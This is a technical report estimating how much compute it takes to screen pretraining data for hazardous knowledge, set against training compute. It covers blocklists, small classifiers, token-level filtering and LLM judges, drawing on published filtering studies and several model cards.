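The largest row is also the least certain. According to the table and O'Brien and colleagues' blog post about the project, Llama 3.3 70B generated the synthetic documents, but the appendix lists Llama 3.1 8B for the rewriting. The published FLOP correspond to about 10,600 tokens per rewritten document for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is plausible for a prompt with examples, a full paper and the new version, but to more than 90,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model. So the team evidently used 70 billion parameters in the calculation, whichever model did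 the rewriting. If it was the smaller one, the row should be about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the compute for the whole screen would equal 0.46% of training compute instead of 0.83% (own calculations).

The table does not separately list the compute used to run Llama for the blocklist. If the 15,231 papers averaged 8,000 tokens, the first round of extraction would have taken about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.05% of training compute (own calculation). The labelling row may already include this compute.

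O'Brien and colleagues expect that a better blocklist would reduce the share by sending fewer documents to the classifier. Many escalated documents are harmless, so there is clearly room to do this. But on their corpus it could save at most the 0.25% that the classifier passes use. A smaller set of synthetic documents would save more. They also suggest that the share may fall for larger models.

### The choice of denominator

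The 0.83% depends on how the team counted training. They used their measured factor of 8.32, which includes recomputation, instead of the usual 6.

With the factor of 6, training takes 2.26 × 10²² FLOP and the share rises:

2.62 × 10²⁰ / (6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion) ≈ 1.16%

On the same basis, the passes alone take 0.34% (own calculations). The claim that screening cost less than 1% of training is therefore true only if recomputation counts as training. Counting it is reasonable, because the GPUs did perform those operations. But most published training totals use the factor of 6, so 1.16% is the right figure to compare with them.

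Counting recomputed operations also affects utilisation. O'Brien and colleagues report that each H100 averaged 558 trillion FLOP per second in training, or 56% of its peak. Without the recomputed operations, utilisation was 41% (own calculation), close to the 43% for the largest DCLM training run.

### The same screen in GPU-hours

In a footnote, O’Brien and colleagues mention that the end-to-end filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s. They put a training run at about 15,632 GPU-hours, or roughly five days on 128 H100s. The comparison is then (own calculations):

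80 GPUs × 36 hours = 2,880 GPU-hours

2,880 / 15,632 ≈ 18%

At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, filtering would cost $5,760 and training about $31,000. The filtering hours probably exclude the Llama work, because the blog post says the main filtering run used no large language models. If the two Llama jobs ran at 10% utilisation, they would add about 500 GPU-hours and raise filtering to nearly 22% of training hours (own calculation).

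H100s running at peak could perform 1.03 × 10²² FLOP in 2,880 GPU-hours. The two passes needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so utilisation was about 0.75%, compared with 56% in training. At 56% utilisation, 80 GPUs would have finished the passes in half an hour. Even at the 7% estimated for the FineWeb-Edu pass, the two passes would have taken about 310 GPU-hours, or 2% of the training time (own calculations).

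The number of documents supports the same conclusion. If the GPUs were classifying for the whole 1.5 days, each one processed about four documents per second (own calculation). Idahl and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, which is ten times as large and also has to generate its labels, processed 22 per second on the same type of GPU.

The team doesn't break down the 1.5 days, so any explanation is conjecture. One possibility is that the team ran ModernBERT entirely with 32-bit numbers, as it did in training. An H100 can perform only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. Against that limit, utilisation would have been 11%.

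Padding could explain much of the rest. If the program padded every chunk to the full 8,192 tokens, the 43 million escalated documents would have filled at least 350 billion token positions, about 3.6 times as many as the published FLOP imply. With both 32-bit arithmetic and full padding, the GPUs would have been running at about 40% of capacity (own calculations), so these two ordinary inefficiencies in the code would be enough to account for the whole 1.5 days.

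The GPUs may also have been idle for part of the 1.5 days. "End-to-end" suggests that this time includes loading the corpus, searching for blocklist terms, splitting text into tokens and writing the results. These steps all run on CPUs, but the 80 GPUs would stay reserved in the meantime. An efficient search should be fast. At the fastText speed reported by Wang and colleagues, 550 billion tokens take about 2,900 CPU-hours, or three hours on 1,000 CPU cores (own calculation). A program that looks for 6,178 terms one at a time could be much slower.

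A hazard screen need not take as much compute as the 18% figure suggests. That figure came from a research team's first run, and the team had little reason to optimise a job that took only a day and a half. But the run did use those GPU hours, and a developer who budgets from the 0.83% and then runs similar code will find that screening takes far more GPU time than expected.

In the image-generator study *No Safe Dose*, the first judge labelled 7.94 million training images in about 370 GPU-hours. In a later round of experiments, three more judges checked those images and all four checked another 1.5 million. This took about 1,500 GPU-hours, while the 11 training runs in that round took about 1,000. The compute per million judgements was almost the same in the two rounds, at 47 and 50 GPU-hours (own calculation). Screening took more compute than training in the later round because the team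 wanted to compare judges and the image generators were small. A developer using one judge to screen data for a large model would see a much lower ratio of screening to training compute.

### What the blocklist saved

Without the blocklist, ModernBERT would have had to read the whole corpus:

2 × 395 million × 550 billion = 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is 1.4% of training compute by the team's count, or 1.9% with the factor of 6. The two passes the team ran took 0.25%, so the blocklist avoided more than 80% of the classifier's work. Including one-off compute, the full screen would have taken about 2.0% instead of 0.83% (own calculations).

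The saving could have been much larger in GPU-hours. If ModernBERT accounted for most of the 1.5 days and its speed had stayed the same, running it on the whole corpus would have taken about 16,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than training the model. A team with efficient code could manage without the blocklist, but a team with slow code may not have enough compute to screen the corpus without it.

A saving of 80% looks low when the blocklist clears more than 90% of documents. The explanation seems to be that the escalated documents are long. The published FLOP for the pretraining pass can be converted back into tokens:

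6.92 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 395 million) ≈ 88 billion tokens

That is about 17% of the 500 billion tokens, in 8.42% of the documents. An escalated document would then average about 2,540 tokens, compared with 1,100 for the others. The pattern is nearly the same in the annealing text, with 20% of the tokens in 9.36% of the documents (own calculations). This makes sense because a longer document has more chances to contain two terms, and scientific papers are long and contain many of them.

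There is another way to arrive at the published number, however. Suppose the team assumed that escalated documents were of average length, and took the cost of a forward pass to be half of their 8.32, or 4.16 FLOP per parameter per token. Then the pretraining pass would need

4.16 × 395 million × 8.42% × 500 billion = 6.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This matches the table to all three digits. For the annealing pass, the same method gives 7.69 × 10¹⁸, about 1% below the published figure (own calculations). Halving 8.32 would also be consistent with the error in the appendix, which assigns the same amount of compute to the forward and backward passes.

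If the team did calculate it this way, the 17% is an artefact of the method. The method would also overstate the compute for the passes, because a forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, not 4.16. With documents of average length, the correct figure for both passes would be 0.12% of training (own calculation). The true value is probably higher, because escalated documents are very likely longer than average. The team could settle the question by publishing the number of tokens that ModernBERT processed.

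A developer planning a screen can best estimate the classifier's work by measuring the share of tokens escalated to it. An estimate based on the share of documents could be off by a factor of two, and by more in a corpus that mixes short web pages with books and papers.

### What other developers disclose

Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Few laboratories describe it in detail. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) complain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that model cards, the documents developers publish with a new model, often omit how much data was filtered and how much compute the filtering took. These omissions make it hard to work out why filtering appears to succeed in some projects and fail in others.

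OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models whose parameters anyone can download. It reports that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. The card gives 2.1 million H100-hours for training the larger model but no corresponding figure for the filters. A filtering pass as long as FineWeb-Edu's 6,000 H100-hours would be 0.3% of that training run (own calculation).

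A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Randomly dropping half of a dataset already known to be about biology takes no classifier and almost no compute. It is also much less precise than screening, because harmless and hazardous documents are equally likely to be removed.

Other model cards give less detail. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the pretraining data only as a general-purpose corpus. The safeguards it lists come later: examples of correct refusals in training, a fixed prompt that restates the safety policy, and filters on user input.

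Research papers tend to give more detail than model cards, though about experiments rather than the models that companies sell. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove CBRN material from pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and report that running their classifiers took a small fraction of pretraining compute.

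In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies publish so little because details of pretraining data are valuable to competitors and could lead to copyright lawsuits. EleutherAI, the group behind the project, has less reason to worry about either. Its staff also chose to filter knowledge that is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so they could publish terms from the blocklist. A company that screens for real weapons knowledge has a good reason to keep its list secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of GPU-hours.

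Disclosure matters more for open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw them after release. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. AISI makes this point about filtering in general, then tests filtering on protein models.

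Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, is unusually detailed about data and compute. The company started with 245 billion web pages, removed exact copies, leaving 97 billion documents, and sorted these by subject with three lightweight classifiers. The report gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens, which imply an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute. One stage of reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours (own calculations).

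Reflection AI describes its safety filtering in a single paragraph. It removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but does not report how much compute this took. The company plans to use detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

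## What does a costlier hazard classifier buy?

In the published comparisons, a larger classifier gains a point or two of accuracy. When Anthropic added its most compute-intensive classifier to a filter for real training data, the filter performed worse. Fine-tuning on labelled examples and scoring single tokens instead of whole documents have each made a larger difference than classifier size.

### Anthropic's comparison

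Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A string match, which measures how densely a document mentions names from a list of hazardous entities, used the least compute. FastText used more, and a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples used more still. They say only that this model is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that fastText uses orders of magnitude less compute.

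Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most expensive, and the team used it in two ways. In the first, they gave it a written definition of hazardous content, and it flagged documents that matched. In the second, they compared an ordinary model with a version specialised in CBRN text, and flagged documents that the specialised version predicted much better. The second method requires processing each document twice.

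The team reports accuracy as F1, which combines recall (the share of hazardous documents that the classifier catches) and precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Prompted Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94. The string match has no score because it looks for only some kinds of hazard. Chen and colleagues judged that Sonnet needed too much compute to scan the whole corpus, so they used the small model. They don't report FLOP, GPU-hours or model sizes, so we can't calculate a screening share for either model. Their judgement is still plausible, given the earlier estimates for judging every document.

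### Why the second step failed

The team also tried Sonnet as a second step after the small model. Presumably, Sonnet reviewed what the small model had flagged, and a document was removed only if both agreed. They then trained models from scratch on the filtered data and tested them on WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. Filtering with the small model alone cut accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. With Sonnet added, filtering raised accuracy slightly instead of reducing it. The rise could be noise, since the published accuracies have errors of 0.4 points, but noise is a less likely explanation for the missing reduction.

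A second step of this kind can only restore documents that the first step removed. If Sonnet wrongly clears a hazardous document, it goes back into the training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones in their classifier test, and that a prompt may not capture a nuanced definition of harm as well as labelled examples do.

The way the researchers built the test set supports the first explanation. They had no labelled documents, so they asked Sonnet to answer harmless chemistry and biology questions, and a version of Sonnet without safety training to answer WMDP questions. Each document answers an exam question and probably stays on its subject throughout. On the web, the same knowledge may take up two paragraphs of a long paper. Sonnet also judged text that Sonnet had written, which may have made the task easier.

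The synthetic test is therefore weak evidence of which classifier is the better filter, even though its hazardous half came from the same set of questions as the final test. The team did review samples of real documents that the classifier had flagged, and found that they matched the target. That review checked precision but couldn't reveal the hazardous documents that the classifier missed.

Adding the string match in parallel brought no consistent improvement either. The team settled on the small model alone.

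### Scoring single tokens

In their medical experiments, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. A document can be mostly harmless and still contain a few useful medical sentences. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

Labelling tokens by hand would be slow, so the labels came from the internal features of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder, a tool from interpretability research, splits the model's internal activity into about 16,000 features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. Language models helped pick out 600 medical features. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features respond strongly to it, or if one responds at all and a neighbouring token is already labelled medical.

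Running Gemma over the whole corpus would take up to 1.7 times as much compute as training the paper's largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters (own calculation: (2 × 9 billion) / (6 × 1.8 billion)). The paper calls this prohibitively expensive and instead uses Gemma's labels on a sample to train a much smaller classifier.

This classifier needs context from both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computing. It combines two small language models, one trained to read left to right and the other right to left. A linear layer trained on the two models' joined vectors for each token then scores that token.

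The paper gives no figure for the cost of running the classifier. An estimate is possible for the 1.8-billion-parameter run, assuming the usual compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, or 36.3 billion tokens (all own calculations):

training the model: 6 × 1.816 billion × 36.3 billion ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

running the largest classifier: 2 × 270 million × 36.3 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 5.0%

pretraining that classifier: 2 × 6 × 224 million × 17.9 billion ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 12%

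The 270 million parameters are those in the layers of both models. Including their embedding tables would raise the 5.0% to 8.2%. The last line starts with a 2 because there are two models. Each is trained on four times the compute-optimal number of tokens. Using Gemma to label the 8.2 million tokens that train the scoring layer adds only about 0.04%, or more if Gemma processed the full documents those tokens came from.

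The table uses the same method for the other classifiers. F1 is for individual tokens in web documents, and the last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Classifier | Parameters | Test F1 | Running it, share of training | Pretraining it, share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.812 | 6.3% | already available |
| One RoBERTa-type encoder | 65 million | 0.834 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
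| Two-direction pair | 2 × 61 million | 0.880 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Same pair, half its training text from PubMed | 2 × 61 million | 0.877 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Larger pair, same text | 2 × 113 million | 0.885 | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Largest pair, same text | 2 × 224 million | 0.894 | 5.0% | 12.2% |

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rebuilt this filter in *DETER*. They call their classifiers small, but the largest pair has 448 million parameters (224 million per model), more than ModernBERT-large. The 61-million-parameter pair is better evidence for small classifiers, since it beat ModernBERT-large by 0.068 while needing about a tenth of the arithmetic per token (own calculations). All of these tests used frozen networks with a linear scoring layer on top, and fine-tuning ModernBERT might have narrowed the gap.

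Increasing each model in the pair from 61 to 224 million parameters, with the same mix of training text, raised F1 by 0.017. It also raised the total compute for screening from 1.5% to 17% of the compute for the training run (own calculations). Most of that goes to pretraining the pair, which only has to be done once. If a developer reused the largest pair for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining the pair would add less than 0.01% to the compute.

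Small gains in accuracy can matter. Rathi and Radford filtered the corpus with each classifier, always removing 20% of tokens, and found that the more accurate classifiers removed medical ability with less damage to other abilities. They also added random errors to the best classifier's labels. When errors were few, even a small increase made the filter significantly less effective.

Filtering tokens instead of documents had a much larger effect. After token filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, it matched one trained with about 1/30. Token filtering needs almost no extra computation, because the network already produces a vector for every token. Scoring a vector takes about 3,600 FLOP, compared with 540 million to run the network on each token (own calculation).

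The advantage looks smaller after an attacker retrains the model. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned filtered 1-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering and 0.23 million after token filtering. It took 2.09 million when they had also used one in every 50 pretraining steps to push the model away from predicting the removed documents. All three amounts are tiny for an attacker. The extra pretraining steps add about 2% to training compute, so in this test they were a better use of compute than a finer filter.

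### When hazardous text is rare

A classifier can be accurate by ordinary standards and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose that 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is hazardous, and that a classifier catches 95% of the hazardous tokens and wrongly flags 1% of the others (all own calculations):

hazardous tokens removed: 95% × 15 billion ≈ 14 billion

harmless tokens removed: 1% × 14,985 billion ≈ 150 billion

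precision: 14.25 / (14.25 + 149.85) ≈ 8.7%

More than nine in ten of the removed tokens are harmless. A developer can usually replace 1% of a corpus, but the false alarms will probably be concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous material, such as ordinary virology. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt chemistry and biology.

Precision depends heavily on how common the target is. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Towards Safer Pretraining* that 2.1 to 4.1% of the text in web corpora is toxic, meaning it promotes hatred, self-harm, crime or similar harms. At a prevalence of 3%, the same classifier would have a precision of 75% (own calculation).

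Glarou and Jaggi measured this trade-off on ordinary web documents with a medical classifier built on a small encoder. At a low threshold, the classifier caught 99% of medical documents with 45% precision. At a high threshold, it caught only 51%, but with 94% precision. Their figures imply that about 9% of the corpus is medical, and that the classifier wrongly flagged 12% of other documents at the low threshold and 0.3% at the high one. If only 0.1% of documents were medical, precision would fall to 0.8% at the low threshold and 13% at the high one (own calculations, treating shares of tokens as shares of documents).

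This also makes F1 scores from different papers hard to compare. Glarou and Jaggi report an F1 of 0.78 for their document classifier, and Rathi and Radford report 0.941 for theirs, on the same subject and web corpus. But if half of the test documents had been medical, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier would have scored about 0.94 at its low threshold (own calculation). Most of the gap could therefore come from differences in the mix of test documents.

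### What a second stage changes

The usual remedy for low precision is to send flagged text to a better judge. In the example, the first classifier flags 164 billion tokens, or 1.1% of the corpus. The table assumes that this classifier has 0.4 billion parameters and that the judge has 70 billion and confirms 95% of the hazardous text it receives. The judge also wrongly confirms some of the harmless text, and the table includes results for two rates of this error. The last column compares the compute with that needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus. All figures are this report's own calculations.

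| Screen | Hazardous tokens missed | Harmless tokens removed | Precision | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier only | 0.8 billion | 150 billion | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| With a judge that wrongly confirms 5% | 1.5 billion | 7.5 billion | 64% | 4.9% |
| With a judge that wrongly confirms 20% | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 31% | 4.9% |
| Lower first threshold (99% caught, 5% wrongly flagged), then the 5% judge | 0.9 billion | 37 billion | 27% | 17% |

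The judge saves at least 120 billion harmless tokens from removal, but it nearly doubles the amount of hazardous text that gets through. A developer can reverse most of that increase by lowering the first threshold, as in the last row. The judge then has to process almost five times as much text, which accounts for most of the compute.

Running the judge on the 164 billion tokens is affordable. At the Gemini 2.0 price and text lengths used earlier, it would cost about $37,000, roughly 1% of the cost of judging the whole corpus (own calculations).

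The 5% and 20% are guesses, and the harmless text that reaches a judge may be harder to classify than most, because the first classifier has already wrongly flagged it. Anthropic's failed second step shows that a judge can do well on a test set and still add nothing in practice. O'Brien and colleagues had more success with a much smaller, fine-tuned second stage, which nearly halved the share of documents removed from the last phase of training. But their models showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities even when everything the blocklist flagged was removed. For a narrow subject, a developer might reasonably accept low precision and do without a judge.

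### Labels and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning made the largest difference in Mendu and colleagues' tests. HateBERT, an encoder built to detect hate speech, scored an F1 of 0.39 on web pages covering five kinds of harm. After fine-tuning on about 250,000 pages labelled by GPT-4 Omni, it scored 0.81, with no increase in the compute needed to classify a page. Switching to Longformer, an encoder for long texts, raised the score to 0.83. Raising its input limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens per page brought the score to 0.85 but took up to about twice the compute.

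GPT-4 Omni also labelled the test pages, so these scores measure agreement with its labels. On a separate set of 491 pages labelled by people, GPT-4 Omni itself scored 0.83. The same prompt worked far less well with other models; Gemma 2 27B, for example, scored 0.35 and missed more than three quarters of the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni, so Gemma might do better with a different one. A developer therefore has to test each combination of prompt and model on labelled pages rather than rely on the model's size.

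The evidence for pretraining on specialist text is weaker than Rathi and Radford suggest in their summary, which credits domain-specific pretraining. Replacing half of the pretraining text with medical papers raised F1 by only 0.004 on their mixed validation set and lowered it by 0.003 on web documents. In their tests, SciBERT and BioLinkBERT, two encoders trained on scientific and biomedical text, both did worse than ModernBERT-large. Larger gains came from training new networks on the kind of web text to be screened and from having the networks read it in both directions.

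Precise labels seem to matter less than relevant ones. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole sentences or documents instead of single tokens, the resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse. This is encouraging for subjects such as weapons, which may have no ready-made set of features.

Labeling also takes little compute at this scale. Glarou and Jaggi had a Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters label each of 50,000 web documents five times and took the majority vote. At 1,500 tokens per reading, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 0.02% of what a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier needs to read 15 trillion tokens (own calculation). A developer could label ten times as many documents from its own corpus, have experts check some of them, and still use far less compute than doubling the classifier's size would add.

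## How does the share change as models grow?

Screening every training token once with a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier takes 1.9% as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.03% as much as training a 405-billion-parameter model (own calculation). The classifier uses the same compute per token regardless of the size of the model being trained, while training compute per token grows with model size. The share therefore falls when developers spend extra compute on more parameters, but not when they spend it only on more data. It would also stop falling if larger models needed proportionally larger classifiers.

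### The formula and a worked table

In the formula for the screening share, the 2 and the 6 reduce to a factor of 3, and the one-off cost adds a second term:

share = classifier parameters / (3 × active parameters) × screened-to-trained ratio + one-off compute / training compute

The table leaves out the second term. All its figures are own calculations.

| Active parameters of the trained model | 0.4-billion-parameter classifier, one token screened per token trained on | Same classifier, ten tokens screened per token trained on | 70-billion-parameter judge, one token screened per token trained on |
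|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 4.4% | 44% | 780% |
| 7 billion | 1.9% | 19% | 330% |
| 37 billion | 0.36% | 3.6% | 63% |
| 70 billion | 0.19% | 1.9% | 33% |
| 405 billion | 0.03% | 0.33% | 5.8% |

A screen that runs early in the pipeline could realistically read ten tokens for each one the model trains on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied the DCLM filters to a random sample of Common Crawl. Basic rules kept 13% of the tokens, and the full pipeline kept 2.1%. A hazard screen placed straight after the rules would read about 6 tokens for each training token, and a screen of the raw crawl would read 48 (own calculations). Running the hazard screen last avoids nearly all of this extra reading.

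The judge's share of compute remains substantial up to much larger model sizes than the small classifier's does. It drops below 1% only when the trained model has more than 2.3 trillion active parameters (own calculation).

The share of training compute spent on one-off work falls fastest, because that work doesn't grow with either the model or the corpus. The biology screen in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP of one-off work, plus 140 million FLOP per token of the corpus for the two passes. If a developer ran the same screen over 15.6 trillion tokens for a 405-billion-parameter model, screening would take 0.006% of training compute instead of 1.16%. The one-off work would make up 8% of the screening compute instead of 70% (own calculations).

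### More parameters, more data or more repeats

A common recipe for getting the best model from a given amount of compute is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is then 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of compute, and the share falls at the same rate:

share = (classifier parameters / 3) × √(120 / training compute)

With a hundred times the compute, the model has ten times the parameters and the screening share is a tenth as large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the share would shrink by a factor of 2.2 each year under this recipe (own calculation).

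Many developers don't follow the recipe. They train smaller models on far more text, because smaller models cost less to run once deployed. For one of their projections, Mohri and colleagues assume 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio they take from DeepSeek V4, a 2026 family of open-weight models. If a developer raises the ratio from 20 to 600 for a model with 7 billion parameters, training takes 30 times the compute and the classifier processes 30 times as much text, so the share stays at 1.9%. If the training compute is fixed instead, the same increase makes the model 5.5 times smaller and the share 5.5 times larger (own calculations).

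Repeating text lowers the share, because the classifier needs to read a document only once, however often the model trains on it. According to earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite, the gains from training on repeated data diminish after about four passes. Four passes cut the share for a 37-billion-parameter model from 0.36% to 0.09%. If the corpus stops growing, the screening compute is constant and the share is inversely proportional to training compute, so a hundredfold increase in training compute cuts the share to a hundredth. Using one screened corpus for several models also lowers the share. Screening once for models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters takes 0.028% of their combined training compute, whereas the same screening would take 1.7% of the smallest model's training compute (own calculations).

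Very large training runs may also use less filtered data. Mohri and colleagues compared an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, they predict that the whole 240-trillion-token crawl will give better results than a rule-filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest training run with a public estimate. A 0.4-billion-parameter classifier would use 0.00002% of that compute to read the entire crawl (own calculations). The screening itself would be harder, because the hazard screen might be the only filter left and would have to work on much messier text.

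The share falls only if the classifier grows more slowly than the model. For the share to stay at 1.9% as the model grew from 7 to 405 billion parameters, the classifier would have to grow from 0.4 to 23 billion. If the classifier grew with the square root of the model's size, it would reach 3 billion parameters and the share would fall to 0.25% (own calculations).

### Why sparse models pay more

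*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), a study of one sparse (mixture-of-experts) model's speed on AMD hardware, lists 284 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active. Running a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier takes 1.0% as much compute as training this model, but only 0.05% as much as training a dense model with 284 billion parameters, all of them active (own calculations). The percentages differ because the classifier uses the same amount of compute in both cases, while the dense model needs about 22 times as much training compute per token as the sparse one.

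This matters for a hazard screen because parameters that are inactive for a given token can still store facts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) attributes the gap between Flash and the larger V4 model on knowledge tests to the larger model's parameter count, though the comparison doesn't separate the effects of total and active parameters. If total parameters determine how much a model remembers, a sparse model could remember hazardous material as well as a dense model that took much more compute to train, but the same screening would add a larger share to the sparse model's training compute.

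### Four real training runs

The next table applies the formula to models with published sizes and token counts, assuming that a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier reads each training token once. The last three columns are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Screening FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 0.55 trillion | 2.3 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.9% |
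| Reflection AI's Beam | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²² | 0.57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.03% |

Beam and DeepSeek-V3 took almost the same amount of training compute, but Beam's share is 60% higher because its developer used fewer active parameters and more text. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B have corpora of about the same size, so the screening pass takes about the same compute for each. DeepSeek-V3's share is 11 times higher because Llama has 11 times as many active parameters.

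For frontier models, outsiders usually have only an estimate of total training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That much compute would train a dense model with 2 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and the classifier's share would be 0.007%. At 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have 370 billion parameters and the share would be 0.04% (own calculations).

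One per cent of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP total is enough for a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier to read 6,250 trillion tokens, which is 26 times the DCLM crawl. Alternatively, a 70-billion-parameter judge could read 36 trillion tokens (own calculations). These figures require no guess about the model. At this scale, a developer could have a large model read a whole training corpus within that one per cent.

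### The table in GPU-hours

This conclusion is weaker when the share is measured in GPU-hours, because classifiers tend to use little of their processors' capacity. The share of GPU-hours is the share of compute multiplied by the utilisation in training and divided by the utilisation in screening. The table assumes 40% utilisation for training and uses earlier estimates for screening, which are 7% for the FineWeb-Edu pass and 0.75% for the *Deep Ignorance* filtering run. All figures are our own calculations for the 0.4-billion-parameter classifier.

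| Active parameters of the trained model | Share of FLOP | Share of GPU-hours, screening at 7% | Share of GPU-hours, screening at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 4.4% | 25% | 240% |
| 7 billion | 1.9% | 11% | 100% |
| 37 billion | 0.36% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 70 billion | 0.19% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 405 billion | 0.03% | 0.19% | 1.8% |

The last column is what a developer would get by running slow code over a whole corpus without a blocklist.

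Two of the real runs have published GPU-hours. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, quotes DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million hours for DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Meta gives 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Both totals imply a training utilisation of about a third. Screening DeepSeek-V3's corpus would take about 47,000 GPU-hours (1.7% of the training total) at 7% utilisation, and about 440,000 (16%) at 0.75%. For Llama's slightly larger corpus, the shares would be 0.16% and 1.5% (own calculations).

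Even the smallest of these percentages amounts to a lot of money. At $2 per GPU-hour, the slow pass over Llama's corpus would cost about $930,000 and the faster one $100,000 (own calculations). The savings would easily pay an engineer to fix the padding and numerical precision, so a developer working at this scale is unlikely to leave the code as slow as a research team's first version.

When a judge writes out its reasoning, its share of compute falls less as models grow than FLOP counts suggest. At the speed Essential AI measured for Qwen2.5-72B, labelling a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens would take about 8 million GPU-hours. That is about a quarter of the GPU-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but only around 6% of the FLOP. It is nearly three times the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 (own calculations, treating the different GPUs as equal).

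### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The shares above compare screening with pretraining alone, but developers now also spend a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and trains on the ones that score well. One stage of reinforcement learning for Beam took about 7 million GPU-hours. Pretraining Beam took about 2.3 million, roughly a third as many, if it ran on H100s at 40% utilisation. Screening the pretraining corpus at 7% utilisation would take 3.3% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, but only 0.8% as many as pretraining and that reinforcement learning stage combined (own calculations, assuming the same type of GPU throughout).

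The share falls less in FLOP, because GPUs spend much of their time in reinforcement learning writing text one token at a time, at low utilisation. The formula can cover this stage too. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, which makes 8. A developer who had the classifier read all of this text as well would spend

classifier parameters / (4 × active parameters)

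or 0.27% for a model with 37 billion active parameters (own calculation, if the model trains on everything it writes). This is slightly below the 0.36% for pretraining, so counting reinforcement learning on both sides of the ratio hardly changes it. The share drops sharply only if the extra text goes unscreened.

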